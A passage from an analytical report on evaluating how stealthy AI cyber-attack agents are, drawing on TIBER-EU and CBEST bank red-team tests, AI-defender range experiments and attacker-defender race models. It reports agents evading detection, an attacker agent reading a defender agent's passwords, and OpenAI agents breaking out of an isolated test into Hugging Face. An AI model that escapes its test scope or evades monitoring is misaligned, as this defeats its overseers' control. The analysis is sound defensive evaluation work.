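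In TIBER-EU, the red team and the defenders then hold a joint replay within ten weeks of the end of the attack. They go through the test step by step, discussing how each action worked and what the defenders could do differently. The replay is meant for learning, but it can also correct the measurements. For example, if an analyst closed a ticket on day 5 because an odd login looked like a software fault, the red team can say whether the login was theirs. If it was, the defenders saw the intruder four weeks before they recognised it. CBEST's guide instead provides for interviews, in which the testers question the firm's security staff after the attack.

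### Scores for the firm, not the attacker

Neither framework sets out a stealth score for the red team. A TIBER-EU test has no pass or fail, because its purpose is to show the firm its strengths and weaknesses. The reports may use any format, so one firm could measure detection time to the first alert and another to the incident ticket. The firm's summary for the authority must list any detections by the defenders (rule reproduced in Springlex, 2025), but the ECB's *TIBER-EU Test Summary Report Guidance* (2025) asks only for a high-level timeline. The summary could easily leave out exact detection times that were in the detailed reports.

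CBEST scores the firm, not the testers who attack it. After the attack, the testers assess the firm's ability to detect and respond, using quantitative and qualitative indicators. The process resembles the threat intelligence assessment, in which the firm scores itself first and the assessors then challenge the scores, partly by comparing the firm with similar ones. The Bank of England's *STAR-FS Detection & Response Capability Assessment Guide* (2024), for a related scheme, has a table of quantitative indicators scored low, medium or high.

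These scores can't also be used to rank attackers. Each firm hires its own testers and faces its own scenarios, so each result depends on the attacker, the scenario and the defender together. Separating their effects would require several red teams to attempt the same scenarios at the same firms, which no regulator is likely to arrange.

The Bank of England publishes pooled findings from completed CBEST tests in reports such as the *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025). The *2024 CBEST Thematic* (2024) is meant to share lessons with the whole UK financial sector, and regulators also use the findings to set their own priorities (*2023 CBEST Thematic*, 2023).

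American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics* quotes the regulators on continuing "gaps in firms' foundational cyber defenses" and points to weak identity controls and slow or incomplete software updates. Because of these gaps, a quiet attack doesn't necessarily show skill at hiding, since an intruder may go unnoticed simply by logging in with an account that the bank should not have left open.

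A commentator in Professional Security's *Bank of England on cyber defences* says many financial firms still struggle to detect attacks, partly because attackers disguise them and partly because detection rules are poorly tuned. He also says that 13 CBEST tests identified 469 successful tactics, an average of 36 per test. Calculating a detection rate would require the number of tactics the red teams tried and the number the defenders noticed. The count of successful tactics can't replace the second figure, because a tactic can succeed even if somebody notices it.

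### How help changes a detection time

A red team that gets stuck can receive a "leg-up", which is information or access from the control group. In TIBER-EU, the control group and the authority must both approve it, and the red team must log it. The control group shouldn't hand over a flag directly or switch off a security control. It must also prepare the help carefully, since creating a new account during an attack could itself raise an alert.

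In the invented test, the red team received an account on day 30, and the defenders recognised the intrusion four days later. Without the account, the red team might have stayed stuck and unnoticed until the end of week 12, found its own way to the payment system on day 60, or tried something desperate on day 31 and set off an alarm. The 33 days therefore do not estimate how long an unaided attacker would have stayed hidden.

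An evaluator would do better to report two results. The unaided attack went undetected for at least 29 days, and the evaluator can treat it as a run censored at day 29. An attacker who started with the extra account and the earlier foothold then went undetected for four days. The censoring isn't independent of the attack's progress, because control groups help red teams that are stuck.

Help from the control group can also make a red team look stealthier by removing a stage in which the defender might have caught it. Suppose an attack has three stages, and a red team that has gone unnoticed so far has a 50, 40 and 50 per cent chance of completing each one unnoticed. Its undetected success rate is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 10 per cent. If the control group always helps it past the middle stage, the rate rises to 0.5 × 0.5, or 25 per cent, although the team is no better at hiding.

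Information given in advance has a similar effect. TIBER-EU lets the firm tell the red team about its people and systems, because a real attacker could spend months finding this out. A red team that already knows which server holds the payment records doesn't have to scan for it. CBEST testers can also simulate a weakness that the firm has just repaired, if the firm learned of it through the test's intelligence work. An evaluator who records only help given during the attack will miss these advantages.

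Weak AI agents can look careful just because they fail early. Evaluators could prevent this by giving a stuck agent the account it failed to obtain, so that it attempts the next stage, and comparing its behaviour there with that of stronger agents. A run with this help would still count as a failure in the undetected success rate, but it would add data on the later stages.

The rule for giving help needs to be the same for every agent, because otherwise an agent's stealth score could depend on how generous the evaluator is. TIBER-EU red teams plan in advance what help ("leg-ups") they are likely to need, with deadlines for providing it. An evaluator could adopt a strict version of this, such as giving the same account to every agent that hasn't reached the fourth milestone after six hours.

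### What laboratories can copy

AI defenders in a laboratory are easier to keep uninformed than human defenders in a bank, because the evaluator can leave the warning out of the models' prompt. But a defender on a range where every session contains an attack may still guess that one is coming, particularly if little else happens. Including sessions with ordinary user activity and no attack would make that guess less useful and would also show how often the defender raises false alarms. Human defenders will usually know they are in a study, but the evaluator can hide when an attack will begin or whether there will be one.

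An agent's log can be more complete than a human red team's, because software records every command. A joint reconstruction would match the log to the defender's tickets, including those wrongly closed. This could settle cases that automatic matching by time leaves open, such as two suspicious events on one machine in the same minute.

The agent is less useful in the replay than a human tester, who can answer the defenders' questions about why she chose one server over another. The agent can also explain its choices, but its explanations may not give the real reasons. The evaluator should therefore base the reconstruction on the commands and their effects, and use the agent's explanations only to decide where to look.

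### What doesn't carry over

The detailed reports are highly confidential because they describe how to break into a bank. Firms may remove machine names and network addresses even from the copies that regulators receive, and CBEST requires them to remove technical details such as command lines. Outside researchers therefore can't recalculate the detection times or check which alerts belonged to the attack. Researchers who test AI agents on a fictional company's network can publish far more, although details of what a commercial product fails to detect would still be sensitive.

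Tests of one firm are also too rare to give a reliable detection rate. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a defender detects an attacker less than 5 per cent of the time, a red team needs 59 independent runs without a detection. A firm that faces three scenarios every three years would need 59 years, even if the scenarios in each test were independent and the firm never changed. But the firm has to change, because each test ends with a plan to repair the weaknesses that the red team found. The ECB calls these tests "snapshots rather than comprehensive assessments".

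To repeat a test, an evaluator has to be able to restore the system afterward, which rules out live banking systems. A firm could instead copy part of its network, with the same detection products, as AISI did when it tested agents on a copy of its own research platform. The copy would allow dozens of runs under the same conditions, but it would lack the firm's customers and most of its staff, any of whom might notice a real intruder.

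Some of the results also rest on expert judgement. A red team decides whether detection was "adequate", and the defenders can accept or reject its findings. These judgements help a firm decide what to repair, but two red teams could reach different conclusions from the same timeline. Recorded times and outcomes are more reliable evidence for comparing AI agents than overall impressions.

### Could an AI agent join the red team?

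CBEST and TIBER-EU both make people responsible for the attack. CBEST requires certified individuals to sign off on all major activities. If a TIBER-EU team is drawn from the firm's own staff, it needs a leader and at least two other members, all of whom have worked at the firm for a year. An agent could plausibly be one of their tools, as AI already is for Mandiant's red teams.

An AI agent would be harder to supervise than a human red team. The control group can halt a TIBER-EU test at any time, but it is only required to meet with the red team weekly, though daily contact is recommended. An agent that takes two actions a minute would take about 20,000 between weekly meetings. Contracts for these tests forbid attacks on systems outside the agreed scope, but an agent may attack them anyway. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test that was supposed to keep them isolated. A bank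 would need software that checks each action before the agent carries it out, and these checks could make the agent slower and quieter than one used by a criminal.

TIBER-EU might let a firm include an AI attacker under scenario-X, which allows attacks that the intelligence company expects but hasn't yet seen. The firm could also argue that an AI attacker belongs in an ordinary scenario, since criminals and states already use agents. If human testers carried out the other two scenarios, the same defenders would face both kinds of attacker without knowing which was which. One test couldn't establish whether the agent was stealthier, because the scenarios would still differ in their targets and order. A regulator could begin to compare agents with human testers on real networks by collecting such results from many firms and varying which scenario the agent received.

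## Which attacks need stealth, and how much should a stealth score change a risk estimate?

A bank's red team has to stay hidden for weeks, but a criminal who wants one database may need to stay hidden for only an hour. A stealth score can therefore matter a great deal for the first kind of attack and very little for the second.

| Kind of attack | How long the attacker must stay hidden | What detection costs the attacker |
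|---|---|---|
| Long-term espionage | Months or years | The access, and everything it would have yielded later |
| Pre-positioning in infrastructure | Until the attacker wants to use the access, perhaps years | The ability to cause damage later |
| Ransomware | Until the ransom note, usually days | One victim's ransom |
| Quick data theft | An hour to a few hours | Whatever the attacker hasn't copied yet |
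| Destructive attack | Until the damage starts, or throughout if the sabotage is gradual | The attack, if defenders act in time |
| Mass exploitation of weak targets | Minutes to hours per target | One target among many |

A spy's access gains value the longer it lasts, because new documents keep arriving. The BRICKSTORM intruders in Mandiant's cases stayed for nearly 400 days. One detection can also end a whole campaign. Anthropic could see all the attacks in the 2025 Claude Code campaign because they ran through its service. Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect future attackers to spread their work over several AI providers. They also suggest an agent could read documents inside the victim's network and send out only the valuable ones, which would leave less traffic to notice.

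Pre-positioning means breaking into systems such as power or water networks to disrupt them later. The intruder gains little until the disruption, so discovery before then wastes the effort. Mittelsteadt and colleagues discuss intruders who use the victim's own administrative tools, citing a 2024 advisory by CISA and other agencies, *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*. Defenders have caught such intruders by learning their habits, but AI agents may vary their behaviour too much for this to work.

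In Mandiant's cases, ransomware gangs that announced themselves typically did so within days. But the fastest quarter of attackers stole data in just over an hour in 2025, down from almost five hours in 2024, according to Palo Alto Networks figures in Hindustan Times' *The war between businesses and hackers enters a perilous new phase*. The article adds that a typical firm may take days to detect a breach.

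Destructive attacks vary in how much stealth they need. RCR Wireless' *The age of AI warfare* (2025), an opinion article, describes how WannaCry, a self-spreading ransomware program, crippled institutions around the world within days in 2017. The damage was obvious to its victims. Stuxnet, which sabotaged Iranian centrifuges, relied on stealth because its damage was gradual, and operators who found the cause could have stopped it.

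Attackers who exploit weak targets in bulk can lose many of them and still succeed. Mittelsteadt and colleagues describe a campaign against FortiGate firewalls on several continents, in which attackers used the open model DeepSeek for reconnaissance and Claude for the harder work. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that cheap agents also make it worthwhile to attack niche systems that once required too much manual effort.

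### The race between attacker and defender

In most of these attacks, the attacker wins if

time to objective < time to detection + time to effective response.

Suppose that both sides' total times are random and follow exponential distributions, so that each side has the same chance of finishing in any given minute, however long it has already taken. If the attacker's mean time is a and the defender's is m, the attacker wins with probability

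P = m / (a + m).

| Attacker's mean time | Defender's mean time | Attacker wins |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 8 hours | 67% |
| 4 hours | 16 hours | 80% |
| 1 hour | 8 hours | 89% |

Only the ratio of the two times matters, so an attacker can make up for poor stealth with speed. But working faster can also make an attacker easier to notice. If the attacker in the last row worked so noisily that the defender needed only 2 hours, its chance of winning would fall back to 67 per cent.

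Speed doesn't help a spy whose objective is to stay for 90 days. With a constant detection rate, the chance of lasting that long is e^(−90/m), where m is now the mean number of days to detection. That chance is 5 per cent if m is 30 and 22 per cent if m is 60. Doubling m therefore multiplies the spy's chance of success by more than 4, whereas doubling the defender's time in the four-hour race multiplied the attacker's chance by 1.2.

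*Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (Lohn, 2025) also assumes a constant detection rate. The rate may fall as an intrusion goes on, as it did on the enterprise range in *Synthetic APTs*. Suppose defenders find half of all intruders after one day and the rest at a constant rate, with a mean of 59 days. The overall mean is still 30 days, but 11 per cent of intruders last 90 days, compared with 5 per cent if one constant rate applied to all of them.

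Lohn also points out limits to the attacker's speed. A network's connection limits how fast files can leave it, and an attacker who sends a phishing email has to wait for somebody to open it. Defenders can slow an attacker further by limiting transfers or requiring human approval for risky actions.

A stealth score covers only the first part of the defender's time. If detection takes a mean of d hours and response another r hours, both exponential and independent, the attacker wins with probability

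P = 1 − a/(a + d) × a/(a + r).

The table shows what doubling the detection time is worth to an attacker who needs a mean of 4 hours.

| Mean response time | Attacker wins if d = 6 hours | Attacker wins if d = 12 hours | Gain from stealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 60% | 75% | 15 points |
| 2 hours | 73% | 83% | 10 points |
| 24 hours | 94% | 96% | 2 points |

An attacker usually wins against a defender who takes a day to respond, whether or not the attacker is quiet. At Organization A in CISA's exercise, where alerts led to no effective response, better stealth would have helped the red team very little. Slow or misdirected responses may also help explain the weak link between detection time and outcome in *Synthetic APTs*.

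### Adding AI defenders to a range

In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (April 2026), Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues compared AI attackers' results with and without AI defenders. They first tested the attackers on undefended commercial training labs. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, although in one session it got 5 of its 19 flags from solutions published online. The comparison itself used MHBench, an open-source platform, and two ranges later used in *Synthetic APTs*. CYBER RANGES, which supplied those two ranges, employs some of the paper's authors.

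The defenders had maps of the network, administrators' passwords and access to the monitoring tools, while the attacker had to discover the network for itself. In one early session the two agents shared a machine, and the attacker read the defender's instructions, including its passwords. The researchers then put the agents on separate machines.

Without defenders, Opus 4.6 captured 67 of 164 flags (41 per cent) in one-hour sessions on eight MHBench networks. The researchers then added defenders to two of these networks in three arrangements.

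| Defence | Flags captured, 6 machines | Flags captured, 30 machines |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 | 20 of 30 |
| One defender on one machine | 4 of 6 | 18 to 21 of 30 |
| A defender on every machine | 0 | 0 |
| One defender controlling all machines | 0 | 0 |

Guarding a single machine helped so little because of how the networks were laid out. On the smaller network, the defender secured its web server within five minutes, so the attacker went through a second server with the same flaw. The larger network had ten servers with that flaw. A defender on one of that network's database machines never encountered the attacker, because the attacker didn't find a way into that part of the network. A stealthier attacker would probably have captured about as many flags.

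The zeros in the table may overstate how well the defenders did. On the larger network, their firewall rules made every server unreachable, which would also stop a company from doing business. The score counts only flags, so it did not penalize the defenders for this.

On the enterprise range, the attacker compromised 11 of 13 machines in just over four hours when there was no defender. With Opus 4.6 defending, it compromised 6 in twelve hours. The defender had changed the company's passwords but left default passwords on its monitoring tools, and the attacker used those tools to read the new passwords in the logs. The drop from 11 to 6 is weak evidence that the defender helped, because an earlier session without a defender, in which workstations crashed, had also ended with 6.

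The undefended military range took the attacker about 48 hours over five sessions. Both defended sessions lasted less than seven hours, so the fairest comparison is with the first undefended session, in which the attacker compromised 3 machines in about four hours. It compromised none in either defended session. When alias2-mini was the defender, the attacker went unnoticed, but strong passwords and limits on login attempts still kept it out.

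Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues conclude that AI defenders reduced attacker success to between 0 and 55 per cent. The 55 per cent probably comes from the enterprise range, where 6 machines were lost with a defender and 11 without one. Some of their own results were worse than that. Single-machine defenders left the attacker with 60 to 70 per cent of the flags, and on the enterprise range as many machines were lost with alias2-mini defending as with no defender. Much of the protection that they credit to AI defenders in their headline figure therefore comes from good placement, strong passwords and barriers between parts of the network.

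### Can attackers afford to be noisy?

Some security specialists think noise limits what agents can do to well-defended targets. Jerzy Kramarz of Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat-intelligence division, says most publicly reported agent attacks have been conspicuous, according to @IT's *今は騒がしいAI攻撃もやがて「目立たなくなる」のか？*, a Japanese news report from October 2026. He cites an attack on RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. It involved so many new accounts, uploads and spam messages that the operators noticed within days. In an interview with BCS, Britain's professional body for computing, the intelligence agency GCHQ said AI lets attackers "move faster, not necessarily smarter". The security consultancy NCC Group adds that defenders can use the most capable models more freely than attackers, who have to protect their own operational security.

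AISI is more cautious. Its April 2026 assessment concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company networks once it has access. AISI is uncertain about well-defended networks because it lacks evidence, so its uncertainty doesn't show that those networks are safe. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* similarly argues that relevant assessments will probably need active defenders, which makes them much more complex and expensive.

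Others argue that speed and scale matter more than stealth. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) identifies the speed and efficiency of agents that can run in large numbers as the most critical risk they add. Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect agents to pursue thousands of targets at once and leave defenders less time to respond. According to RCR Wireless, an AI attacker will have reached its objective before human analysts decide what to do.

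In TechRadar's *How AI is reshaping the economics of cyberattacks and defense*, the security firm Dream describes a system that could retry attacks with little effort. Dream says it recovered the workspace of the system, which attacked government bodies in Asia in twelve waves over about four days, with up to eight agents at a time. When one approach failed, the system searched for other techniques and tried again, and it compromised 85 employees' accounts. Dream has a commercial interest in the threat, and its account doesn't include how soon the victims noticed.

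Anthropic considered Mythos Preview so dangerous that it launched an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure critical software, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). Sceptics reply that GPT-5.5 performs about as well on a range of cyber benchmarks. That comparison may show that Mythos Preview isn't unique, but we can't tell from it whether a defender would notice either model.

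The two camps are partly talking about different targets. Recent reports from Microsoft, Palo Alto Networks and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre support both. According to PYMNTS's summary of them, *AI Cyberattacks Leave Businesses Less Time to Respond*, agents can give themselves away with bursts of activity, but many of their attacks succeed through basic security gaps. A noisy agent can still succeed where nobody is monitoring or the response is slow.

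For a well-defended target, Lohn's calculations suggest that stealth matters far more than numbers. In one example, 100,000 attackers try to get through 15 layers of defence. Each attacker learns from its failures and needs about 20 attempts per layer, or 285 failed attempts in all. If u is the chance that an attempt goes unnoticed and N the number of attackers, the chance that at least one gets through is

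L = 1 − (1 − u²⁸⁵)ᴺ.

L is about 4 per cent if defenders detect 5 per cent of attempts, but falls to about one in 100 million if they detect 10 per cent. Mittelsteadt and colleagues, who stress the dangers of speed and scale, cite Lohn's work as a reason to invest in detection.

Under the same formula, ten times as many attackers would raise L from 4 to 36 per cent. Halving the attackers' chance of detection instead, to 2.5 per cent per attempt, would make a breach almost certain. However, the model assumes that the defender responds to every detection by expelling the attacker and repairing all the broken defences. Stealth offers little advantage against an organisation that ignores its alerts.

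The value of retries also depends on why attempts fail. Suppose an agent succeeds in 10 per cent of attempts on average. If every attempt has an independent 10 per cent chance, twenty attempts on one target will produce at least one success 88 per cent of the time. But if the agent always succeeds against one target in ten and never against the others, its chance against a randomly chosen target is still 10 per cent after twenty attempts. Lohn says that today's worms and botnets are close to the second case, while agents that invent new approaches could move towards the first. Running an agent repeatedly on the same range, and restoring the range's defences each time, would help to show which case applies.

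Agents may not stay noisy. Kramarz expects detection to become harder if attackers instruct or train agents to put stealth before speed. Some attackers are already trying to avoid detection in other ways. Mittelsteadt and colleagues report that Google found malware called PROMPTFLUX that uses a language model to rewrite its own code every hour.

### Putting the score into a risk estimate

For each kind of attack and level of defence, an evaluator can estimate

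expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success before an effective response × harm per success.

Stealth mainly affects the second term. It can also affect the first, because an attacker who fears exposure may make fewer attempts.

The undetected success rate is the right value for the second term only if the defender responds immediately. For slower defenders, the evaluator should also count as successes the runs in which the agent reached its objective after detection but before the response would have taken effect. This requires letting runs continue after detection. The invented results below are for 100 runs of each agent against a defender who only watches.

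| Reached the objective | Noisy agent | Quiet agent |
|---|---|---|
| Before detection | 20 | 35 |
| Up to 15 minutes after detection | 10 | 2 |
| 15 minutes to 4 hours after detection | 15 | 3 |
| Later | 5 | 0 |

If the response takes 15 minutes, the noisy agent succeeds in 30 runs and the quiet one in 37. If it takes 4 hours, the noisy agent succeeds in 45 and the quiet one in 40. If there is no response, the noisy agent succeeds in 50 and the quiet one still in 40. The quiet agent is therefore more dangerous to a bank with a fast response team, and the noisy one is more dangerous to a small firm that reads its alerts the next morning. If the response time is unknown, the estimated success rate is 20 to 50 per cent for the noisy agent and 35 to 40 per cent for the quiet one.

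The table suggests how much weight to give a stealth score in different situations. No study has measured these weights, so the ratings are judgements based on the race calculation and the needs of each attack.

| Kind of attack | Little monitoring | Monitoring with a slow response | Monitoring with a fast response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage, pre-positioning, gradual sabotage | Moderate, because outsiders may notice | High | High |
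| Ransomware | Low | Moderate | High |
| Quick theft or destruction | Low | Low | High |
| Mass exploitation | Low | Low | Moderate, because the attacker can move on |

Where the stealth score carries little weight, an evaluator should use the overall success rate without reducing it because the agent was noisy. AISI's results on undefended ranges are therefore more informative about small firms with little monitoring than about banks. Where stealth carries more weight, a success rate from an undefended range is only a starting point, and the risk estimate should stay wide until someone tests the agent against a comparable defender.

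If an agent repeatedly finishes its task unnoticed against a realistic defender, that is a reason to raise the risk estimate for similar targets. A noisy agent may only have lacked the right prompt or tools, which a deliberate attacker could supply, so its score should lower the estimate more for accidental break-ins than for deliberate attacks.

Stealth matters most in espionage and pre-positioning, but short tests provide the least evidence about these attacks. Suppose an agent goes undetected in 59 runs of five and a half hours each. It could be able to stay hidden indefinitely, but if the detection rate is constant, the 95 per cent confidence limit also allows an average of one detection every 108 hours, which would make the chance of lasting 90 days about two in a billion. An intruder that mostly lies dormant would face a lower hourly rate, though the runs can't be used to estimate how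 much lower. An evaluator can use such runs to estimate the chance of getting in unnoticed, but needs much longer tests, or evidence from real intrusions, to estimate the chance of staying hidden.
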